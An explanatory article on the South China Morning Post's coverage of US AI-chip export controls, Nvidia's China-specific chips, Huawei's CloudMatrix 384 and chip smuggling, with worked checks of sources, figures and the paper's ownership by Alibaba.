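# South China Morning Post reporting on US chip export controls and China's response

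## The newspaper, the US chip rules and the chips they cover

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) is an English-language daily newspaper based in Hong Kong. Tse Tsan-tai, a writer and campaigner, and Alfred Cunningham, a British journalist, published its first edition on 6 November 1903. Its publisher describes it in *Our Company* as Hong Kong's English-language newspaper of record. The Chinese technology group Alibaba has owned it since 2016.

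Censors block the paper's website in mainland China. Readers elsewhere can open a few articles before reaching a paywall, which the paper brought back in 2020 after four years without one. SCMP has technology reporters in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so researchers and policy analysts abroad often turn to it for news of the Chinese chip industry. Since 2022 much of that news has concerned US export controls, which require companies to get a licence to sell listed chips, chipmaking tools or software to China. The US government often refuses these licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

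### Why training takes many linked chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Large models have billions of parameters, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so developers usually run them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. The US company Nvidia is the leading designer of GPUs for AI.

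A single GPU is far too slow to train a large language model. Engineers estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take one Nvidia H100, running at 40% of its rated speed, about 500 years. The model also would not fit in the chip's memory, because its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

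Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of GPUs. Each chip processes a share of the text and works out how the parameters should change, and then the chips have to pool their results before any of them can start the next step. If the developer has also divided the model among several chips, they exchange intermediate results even more often. Link ratings count traffic in both directions, so only half the rated speed is available for sending. Sending 100 gigabytes out of a chip takes about 0.2 seconds over a link rated at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and 0.5 seconds over one rated at 400. Engineers can hide some of the delay by having the chips calculate and send at the same time, but expensive chips sit idle for the rest of it, and a long training run repeats the exchange hundreds of thousands of times.

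A GPU also has to fetch data from its own memory, which is often the slowest part of running a finished model (inference). A government can therefore separately limit the speed of a chip's arithmetic, its links and its memory, and BIS has limited each at different times.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Before 2022 the US relied mostly on the Entity List, the BIS list of companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The first Trump administration added the Chinese company Huawei to the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 BIS added limits on the technology itself that applied to all of China.

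Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches 4,800 exactly. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most applications. The same rule restricted the sale of tools to factories in China that make advanced chips, and US citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such a factory. BIS also claimed authority over chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips manufactured in Taiwan.

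Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link of 600 GB/s and a product of 4,992, and the newer H100 was well past them. The rules covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It released the A800 and H800, which had a slower link of 400 GB/s but the same 16-bit arithmetic performance. The Congressional Research Service says the link speed fell from 600 to 400 GB/s for both chips. That is right for the A800, but Nvidia rates the main version of the H100 at 900 GB/s, so the H800 lost more than half of its link speed.

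BIS decided that such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on 17 October 2023 it issued new limits that dropped the test of link speed altogether. They took effect on 17 November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, published a guide to the calculations. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the 2022 product:

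**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

BIS takes the highest result across all the bit lengths a chip can handle. It also adds together the results for all the chips on one circuit board, so a company cannot get under the limit by mounting several weaker chips on it. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The H20 performs about 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

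Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, which applies when half the entries in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. BIS bases TPP on dense matrices, with no skipping, so using the advertised speed would give twice the correct value.

Buyers could get around a limit based only on TPP by using more of the weaker chips. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 for that reason, but a simple cut would have brought in gaming cards and discontinued products. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processing silicon. Newer chips have a higher density because they pack more arithmetic into the same area. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is at least 5.92. Sellers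 may ship some chips below those thresholds to China through a quicker procedure, by applying to BIS at least 25 days ahead. For chips of middling density, this procedure applies from a TPP of 2,400.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the band, and its density, with 814 square millimetres of silicon, is about 2.9, which is also too low to be covered. Nvidia had again cut what BIS measured and left the other specifications alone. The H20 is weak for training but good for inference. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its link is back at 900 GB/s and it reads its memory faster than the H100 does.

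The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. A Chinese firm could still rent time on controlled chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. CSET expected BIS to deal with renting in the following year, but BIS took three years.

### Memory, the H20 and the conditional opening to the H200

In December 2024 BIS imposed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip and feed it data. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips. BIS also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China, even though it contains high-bandwidth memory.

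That lasted until April 2025, when the Trump administration notified Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. Because the requirement came in a notice to the company, news reports of it can't be checked against a published rule. About three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. BIS approved sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution bars federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging for licences, but left open whether the arrangement was lawful. Beijing raised security concerns about the chip.

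On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The policy became a rule on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

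The rule sets strict conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. Exports must not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The volume cap alone rules out the approach behind the A800 and the H20, because a chip designed only for China has no US sales and its export limit would therefore be zero. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance alongside the rule. Since the chips have to enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its share through the tariff.

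US approval of H200 exports led to little trade at first. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported for SCMP that the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. By August, China was letting in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

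Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then jumped to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, but by mid-November the company was no longer shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story that the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle republished. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, so the sales figure cannot be converted directly into a number of H200s.

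The table sets out the six chips. The link column is in GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Link | What Nvidia cut | What allowed sales to China | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Nothing | No limit on chip performance before October 2022 | October 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Link speed, from 600 | October 2022 rule: link below 600 | October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Nothing | No limit on chip performance before October 2022 | October 2022 rule |
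| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Link speed, from 900 | October 2022 rule: link below 600 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Arithmetic, by about 85% from the H100 | October 2023 rule: TPP and density too low; licences from August 2025 | Licence requirement of April 2025, until that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Nothing | January 2026 rule, case by case | October 2023 rule, until January 2026; Nvidia had halted shipments by November 2026 |

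The dates help show whether Nvidia chips reported in a Chinese data centre could have arrived lawfully. An H800 may have arrived lawfully in 2023, but an H200 that was there in 2025 could not have come through an ordinary sale.

### The curbs of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally addressed renting in a rule announced in mid-November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text on the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, so news stories may give any of these dates. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in government usage.

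The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one site or across linked sites. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a cluster of 758, small by the standards of AI training, exceeds the threshold. Centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

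The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

The new limits depend on where the customer is headquartered, and the 90 days are for data centres already doing business with customers headquartered in the embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), an early report, wrongly described the limits as applying to data centres in those countries and the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales.

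*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an article of 25 November in Singapore's Straits Times, cites an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. The article also reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China even though it held some US licences. According to a Reuters report from earlier that month, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter mainland China from Hong Kong.

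## Finding where a report came from and who has an interest in it

An SCMP story about chips may come from the reporter's own interviews, a news agency, a Chinese newspaper or a company's publicity. Four steps, taken in order, usually settle which:

1. Read the byline. A reporter's name, often followed by a city, means that SCMP's own staff wrote the story. "Reuters" or "Bloomberg" means that it is wire copy, which a news agency wrote and SCMP republished.
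2. Find the first source that the writer names. Phrases such as "according to" usually mark the place.
3. Open that source and compare it with the story: the date, the units and what exactly the claim covers. If the source is itself a news report, repeat the second and third steps on it.
4. Ask who gains if readers believe the claim.

The aim is to count separate origins. Ten newspapers that carry one Reuters story still give the reader only one report.

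### The H800 story

The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, from March 2023, has the byline "Reuters", so it isn't independent confirmation of what Reuters reported, and an analyst who cites both is citing Reuters twice. Reuters got the news from an Nvidia spokesman, who said that the company had made a version of the H100 for export to China and that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it.

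Nvidia is a good source on what it has designed, but it also had an interest in selling its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters the next day that Chinese start-ups could look forward to "excellent cloud capabilities" from those three customers.

Anyone can check that Nvidia could sell the H800 without a licence by comparing the chip's link speed of 400 GB/s with the October 2022 rule. The best evidence for the story's claim about the customers would be a statement or a purchase record from one of them.

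### Forecasts from October 2022

SCMP's own reporters wrote its October 2022 stories about the new rules, but much of what they reported was analysts' opinion. In *Tech war*, Che quoted Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research as saying "A siege is forming." The headline was stronger, describing China's drive for chip self-sufficiency as already "under siege".

Che also reported that BIS would apply a "presumption of denial" to items going to Chinese-owned chip factories, but would decide case by case on items for mainland factories owned by multinationals. A reader can check both terms against the rule.

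Liu Zhen reported in another *Tech war* story that analysts expected little effect on the Chinese military "for now", because it used older chips than the rules covered. In *US and China both face tough struggles as war for chip supremacy*, Magnier asked whether American companies could dominate chipmaking again. "The short answer is no," said Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge. Triolo was talking about American factories, so his answer is not evidence that the controls would fail to hold China back.

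Arisa Liu's forecast was right in one respect, since BIS tightened the controls again in 2023, 2024 and November 2026. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has nevertheless prospered. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the company had record revenue of US$3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its net profit was 123.4% higher than a year earlier. Ma was writing for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and quoted observers who thought the results showed an irreversible move to domestic chips.

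The revenue figure comes from SMIC's own results, and there is little reason to doubt it. But for logic chips (roughly, processors), the 2022 rules targeted production at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, which the revenue figure doesn't measure. A chipmaker's revenue is mostly the number of wafers it sells multiplied by their price, so SMIC can set a record by selling more older types of chips, or by charging more for them in a shortage.

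SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the strong quarter to "AI-related" chips, but his examples were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage electrical power. Chipmakers usually produce BCD chips on processes several generations older than 14 nanometres. Ma gave no breakdown of revenue by process, so readers cannot tell from the total how much came from advanced production.

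The controls may have raised SMIC's sales. Customers in China provided 90.8% of its revenue, and some of them probably came to SMIC because they could no longer count on foreign suppliers. A company can gain customers while losing access to the tools it needs for its best chips, so the record is compatible with a siege.

The military forecast is harder to check because China doesn't publish a list of the chips in its weapons and "for now" has no end date.

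### The "nuclear-level" Huawei product

The Week's *Chip wars*, a 2025 press digest, reported that Huawei had launched a "nuclear-level" GPU that outperformed Nvidia's best product and used nearly four times the power of an Nvidia GPU. The Week credited TechRadar, a technology site, which had credited SCMP. But TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* compares the power use of the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 chips, with that of an Nvidia system of 72 GPUs, and The Week described both systems as single chips.

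TechRadar attributed the phrase "nuclear-level product" to unnamed Huawei sources in SCMP's report. AI News' *Huawei AI hardware breakthrough challenges Nvidia dominance* (2025) reports that SCMP was citing STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, and that Huawei had not responded to requests for comment. The two accounts are consistent if STAR Market Daily had quoted unnamed people at Huawei, in which case SCMP was relaying another outlet's anonymous description.

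Li used a similar phrase in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, writing in *Huawei debuts 'nuclear-grade' AI supernode, but power-hungry design puts cooling to test* that Huawei touted the system internally as "nuclear-grade". Both English phrases probably translate the same Chinese words, so Li's report is weak evidence of a second source.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, four of which hold only networking equipment. The authors work for Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI infrastructure company.

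The performance claim also has a named source, Huang Jin, a vice-president of Huawei's cloud business. Zhang's Chinese-language report, *华为云黄瑾*, quoted Huang as saying in May 2025 that the system reached 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion operations per second), 67% more than comparable products. Press reports put Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 at 180 petaflops. Since 300 is 67% more than 180, Huang was almost certainly comparing the same two systems.

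Nvidia's product page lists 360 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, rather than 180, because Nvidia assumes that the chips can skip zeros. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, rates each of the 72 GPUs at 2.5 petaflops without skipping, which gives a total of 180.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, compares the two systems. The table combines the article's power figures with the specifications above. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without skipping.

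| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| Speed of the system, petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.67 times |
| Speed per chip, petaflops | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 times |
| Power use | – | – | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of calculation | – | – | 2.5 times |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it has over five times as many chips, though each is less than a third as fast. According to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025), Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, described the chips as behind American ones "by a generation" and said that Huawei could make up the difference by clustering them. Patel and colleagues thought the extra power use would matter little in China, which has plenty of electricity. They also reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese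 chipmaker, had made most of the processor silicon, which undercuts The Week's description of the chips as "homegrown".

These are rated speeds, and performance on real workloads is a better test. At the launch in April 2025, SiliconFlow's founder said each chip could generate more than 1,920 tokens per second when running the DeepSeek-R1 model. AI News mistakenly reported 1,920 as the output of the whole system, the reverse of The Week's mistake.

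Zuo and colleagues later measured 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with each user receiving at least 20 tokens a second. When they required about 67 tokens a second per user, output fell to 538 per chip. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 on Nvidia's H800. Huawei's 5% lead comes from comparing a controlled test with the average of a live service, and both figures are for running a finished model, not training one.

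*HUAWEI CLOUD technology may end computing power anxiety* (Deng and Sun, 2025) covered the launch in a Chinese business newspaper. The English version calls SiliconFlow "Silicon-based Mobility" and reports that a Huawei vice-president promised "tens of thousands" of CloudMatrix 384 systems in the first half of 2025. Even 10,000 systems would need 3.84 million Ascend 910C chips, but Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had supplied enough silicon for about 1.05 million across 2024 and 2025. The translator may have mistaken a number of chips for a number of systems.

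Huawei itself reported a total of just over 300 systems in September 2025, according to The Star. A year later it reported more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

Huawei had an obvious interest in the comparison with Nvidia, as did SiliconFlow, which was selling a service on the new system. Deng and Sun based part of their comparison on stockbrokers' research, then discussed listed companies that might supply the optical parts and cooling. Brokers earn money when investors trade shares in such companies. When Huawei showed the system publicly in July 2025, its staff declined to comment, and TechCentral, a South African technology site, quoted Patel on how the system compared with Nvidia's.

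Confusing a chip with a system can also mislead researchers who compile public information. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, which put the threshold at about 2,000 petaflops. Huawei would need seven CloudMatrix 384 systems on one site to qualify. To classify a report like SCMP's, a researcher has to know how many chips the system contains, how many systems are at the site and whether they are running.

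### Alibaba's interests and the paper's independence

Alibaba agreed in December 2015 to buy SCMP's media business for HK$2 billion, and completed the purchase in April 2016. It has an interest in much of what the paper reports about chips, because it buys Nvidia's chips for its cloud business, designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head and trains the Qwen models. In February 2025 it announced a three-year investment of 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) in computing and AI infrastructure, according to AI News. Readwise's *China's supernode boom sends warning to Nvidia* lists Alibaba's PanJiu 128, a rival to the CloudMatrix 384, among the Chinese systems on show in Wuzhen.

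Alibaba is also in a legal dispute with the US government. The Pentagon designates it a Chinese military company. In October 2026 a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against a Pentagon rule on lobbying but left the designation in place, according to The Star's *Alibaba wins preliminary injunction against Pentagon lobbying rule* (2026).

These interests don't all favour the same kind of story. Alibaba buys chips, so it gains if Washington lets Nvidia sell to China, but it also designs them, so it may gain if Nvidia stays out. Huawei competes with Alibaba in cloud computing, so a flattering report about Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has no obvious commercial benefit for Alibaba. Such a report does suit the Chinese government, which wants to show that the controls are failing. Most critics of the paper worry more about Beijing's influence than about Alibaba's sales.

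The New York Times, Der Spiegel and The Atlantic have accused SCMP of promoting China's image abroad. In 2018 SCMP interviewed Gui Minhai while he was detained in China. Magnus Fiskesjö, a Cornell academic and a friend of Gui, said that SCMP had given in to Chinese pressure and that readers could no longer trust it as independent. Peter Langan, a former senior editor, said in 2022 that he had resigned after the paper rejected his three-month investigation into human rights abuses in Xinjiang. SCMP replied that the work had not met its verification and publication standards.

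When it bought SCMP, Alibaba promised to uphold the paper's editorial independence. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, said that the fear of interference "reflects a bias of its own", because it assumed that newspaper owners had to hold certain views. He argued that Western news organisations saw China through a particular lens and that the world needed a plurality of views. Journalists had already complained of self-censorship at SCMP in the 1990s and 2000s, under the previous owner, Robert Kuok. In a 2019 survey by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the public rated SCMP the most credible of the city's paid newspapers.

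The best-known cases that critics cite against SCMP concern human rights and politics. They give readers of its chip coverage more reason to wonder which stories it has left out than to doubt a figure that can be traced to a company's accounts or a US rule. SCMP's chip reporters have also done original reporting that the owner's interests don't explain, including interviews with smugglers.

SCMP discloses Alibaba's ownership in stories that mention the company. In the H800 story, the sentence "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post" immediately follows the list of Nvidia's customers. This helps with the fourth step, but a story about the export rules can affect Alibaba without mentioning it, and readers then have to remember the connection themselves.

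Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, looked for a slant in SCMP's coverage of AI by comparing 3,055 news texts from SCMP and the Washington Post. They read some themselves and used software to pick out names and recurring themes in the rest. Both newspapers presented AI as versatile and full of potential, but the Washington Post was more critical of it, while SCMP tended to present it as a source of economic growth and global influence.

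The study doesn't show that Alibaba caused the difference, since the two newspapers are also based in different cities and have different readers. Nguyen and Hekman also didn't test whether the stories were accurate. They published in March 2022, seven months before the first chip rules, so none of the stories they compared could have covered those rules.

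## Checking reports on Nvidia's chips for China and on smuggling

Readers can test the accuracy of SCMP's stories about Nvidia more directly, because company accounts, government records and later events have settled many points that its reporters could not check at the time.

### Chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell

Reuters first reported on the A800 in November 2022, and Nvidia confirmed the news. Che credited Reuters in SCMP's story and added the paper's own finding that a Beijing distributor had already begun promoting the chip to Chinese clients. Che reported no orders or quantities, however, and a distributor can promote a chip before it has any in stock.

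Che dated the US ban on the A100 to August 2022. Washington told Nvidia that month it needed a licence to export the chip, and BIS published its general rule in October, so either date can be correct.

*Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described Nvidia's A800 as a top seller in China. Gregory Allen, an analyst of the controls, told a congressional committee that Nvidia sold "an enormous number" of A800s and H800s to China in the year when it could sell them there, but he had no exact figure. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, but the total includes other products, such as gaming cards.

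Deng's *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia's AI chips before US ban* described a rush to stock up on Nvidia's chips after BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. The evidence was statements from two companies, both taken from published sources. Xiamen Hongxin Electron-Tech, a circuit-board maker, told investors it was talking to several Nvidia distributors. Inspur, a large server maker, was "actively stocking up", according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

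Neither company gave a quantity. Inspur linked its buying to tight supplies throughout the year, so the new rule may be only part of the reason. Hongxin had also ordered more than 9,000 chips from Enflame, one of Nvidia's Chinese rivals, and told investors that stricter limits on Nvidia would leave more room for domestic chips.

The evidence of stockpiling is better for the H20. Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Tencent and SCMP's owner, Alibaba, had amassed about a million H20s before the April 2025 ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts China's total H20 imports before the ban at nearly $18 billion, or the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so that is roughly 1.5 million H20s. Nikkei's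 figure would give the three companies two-thirds of the total, which is plausible for China's biggest internet firms.

SCMP had reported on the H20 as early as November 2023, when a sales manager at a large Beijing distributor told Che that Nvidia would offer Chinese customers the H20, L20 and L2. The Chinese news app CLS.cn had published the news first, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. The sales manager gave Che a second source, but perhaps not an independent one, since both reports could go back to the same Nvidia briefing for distributors.

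Nvidia's later sales show that the distributor was right about the H20. CLS.cn got one detail wrong, which Che repeated with attribution. It reported that all three products were modified versions of the H100, but the L20 and L2 come from a different Nvidia chip family.

Nvidia is the best source on the H20 ban because it risks penalties if it misleads investors. It announced a $5.5 billion charge in a securities filing, as Fortune (2025) reported. It later said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Asia Times.

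Tech Wire Asia (2025) credited SCMP with observing that the H20 was slower than other Nvidia chips but still connected to memory and other chips at high speed. The specifications support this, but SCMP's own staff may not have written it. SCMP's August 2025 article *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* has a Reuters byline, and its source was a US official who spoke to Reuters. According to *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025), Nvidia had already announced the policy change in a blog post.

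### Beijing's reluctance to buy

US permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China did not guarantee that Chinese companies would buy it. Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* reports that regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security problems with the chip, and that the Communist Party's People's Daily ran a commentary headed "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" Officials then sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government work, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

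SCMP examined the reaction to the H200 in January 2026, in an article that Malaysia's The Star republished as *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides*. The Star also prints its own reporting and other agencies' copy, so an article there can be attributed to SCMP only if its credit line names SCMP, as the line at the end of this one does.

SCMP reported that many Chinese commenters saw the offer as a trap to keep China dependent on American technology, but it named none of them. The academics it named were more measured. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Washington mainly wanted to slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, but said the offer might also be a gesture of goodwill. A foreign ministry spokesman said only that China favoured cooperation that benefited both sides. The article is good evidence of what the people it named thought, but not of how widespread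 the suspicion was.

SCMP also mentioned reports that Nvidia hoped to ship H200s by mid-February, and warned that Beijing might not approve the purchases. The warning proved more accurate than the shipping date. In late January Reuters reported that China had approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, which is based on a Reuters report.

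ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer in the first substantial deliveries, according to a Financial Times report that was the basis for The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million in January. A headline about H200 "sales" could refer to the two million ordered, the 400,000 approved or the 20,000 delivered. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, which suggests that more deliveries followed.

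US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was blocking purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry. Lutnick's explanation suited an administration under attack for allowing the sales, but others described the same policy. MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote that Chinese technology companies had cautiously signalled that they needed Nvidia's chips, and that domestic chips were not yet plentiful or powerful enough. Companies may therefore have wanted H200s that their government preferred them not to buy.

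### The smuggling story of June 2023

In June 2023 Che and Iris Deng reported for SCMP that demand for AI chips had created a fast-growing market in smuggled Nvidia GPUs. A vendor in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, said he could get an A100 for 128,000 yuan (US$17,709), 77% more than the suggested retail price of about US$10,000.

Reuters sent reporters to the same district that month. Two vendors offered them small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to the Reuters story republished by The Japan Times. Reuters and SCMP worked separately and found prices within 13% of each other, which makes it unlikely that SCMP's vendor was an isolated case. But both sampled the same district and may have met some of the same traders.

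Both stories give only a rough list price, so the premium is an estimate. If an A100 normally cost $12,000, SCMP's vendor was asking 48% more.

An asking price well above normal is evidence of scarcity, because the seller expects that some buyers can't get the chip for less elsewhere. It doesn't show that anyone paid that price, or even that the seller had a chip. Che and Deng warned that it was hard to verify whether vendors advertising A100s and H100s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had access to the chips.

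The price also can't be used to estimate the size of the trade, because it would stay high whether smugglers brought in 500 chips a year or 50,000, if buyers wanted many more. Che and Deng described one source, a Shanghai engineer surnamed Tang, as one of "thousands" of unofficial intermediaries. Later investigations found far fewer sellers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that August. Tang's "thousands" may have included people who only introduced buyers to sellers, but nobody has confirmed the number.

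Three years later the Financial Times reported that traders were asking as much as 600,000 yuan for a server built around A100s, up from about 200,000 in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. That price isn't directly comparable to the 128,000 yuan reported in 2023, which was for one card. An A100 server usually holds four or eight cards, and the article doesn't give the number.

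| Price of the server | Per card, if it holds four | Per card, if it holds eight |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 yuan (late 2025) | 50,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan |
| 600,000 yuan (2026) | 150,000 yuan | 75,000 yuan |

The 2026 price per card is 17% higher than the one SCMP reported in 2023 if the server holds four cards, and 41% lower if it holds eight. Both results overstate the price of a card, because the buyer also gets processors, memory and a chassis, and memory had become more expensive. The tripling since late 2025 is a sounder comparison, provided that the traders meant similar servers both times. The yuan figures are more reliable than the dollar ones, since Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another.

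The rise in 2026 probably reflects less smuggling. US prosecutors had charged people over a large alleged scheme, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened investigations, and Chinese customs was holding back lawful H200s. GPU rents in China had been lower than in the US when smuggled chips were plentiful, but they rose to match or exceed American rents.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), another Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China in the year of SCMP's story, or plausibly a few thousand. That fits a market in which vendors offered small numbers at high prices. But CNAS relied partly on press reports from Shenzhen, so its estimate is not independent evidence that the market existed.

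CSIS wrote in the same month that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were "already in China". It also mentioned smuggling in that sentence, so a hurried reader could think all of these chips were smuggled. The number probably includes A100s that Chinese companies bought before the ban.

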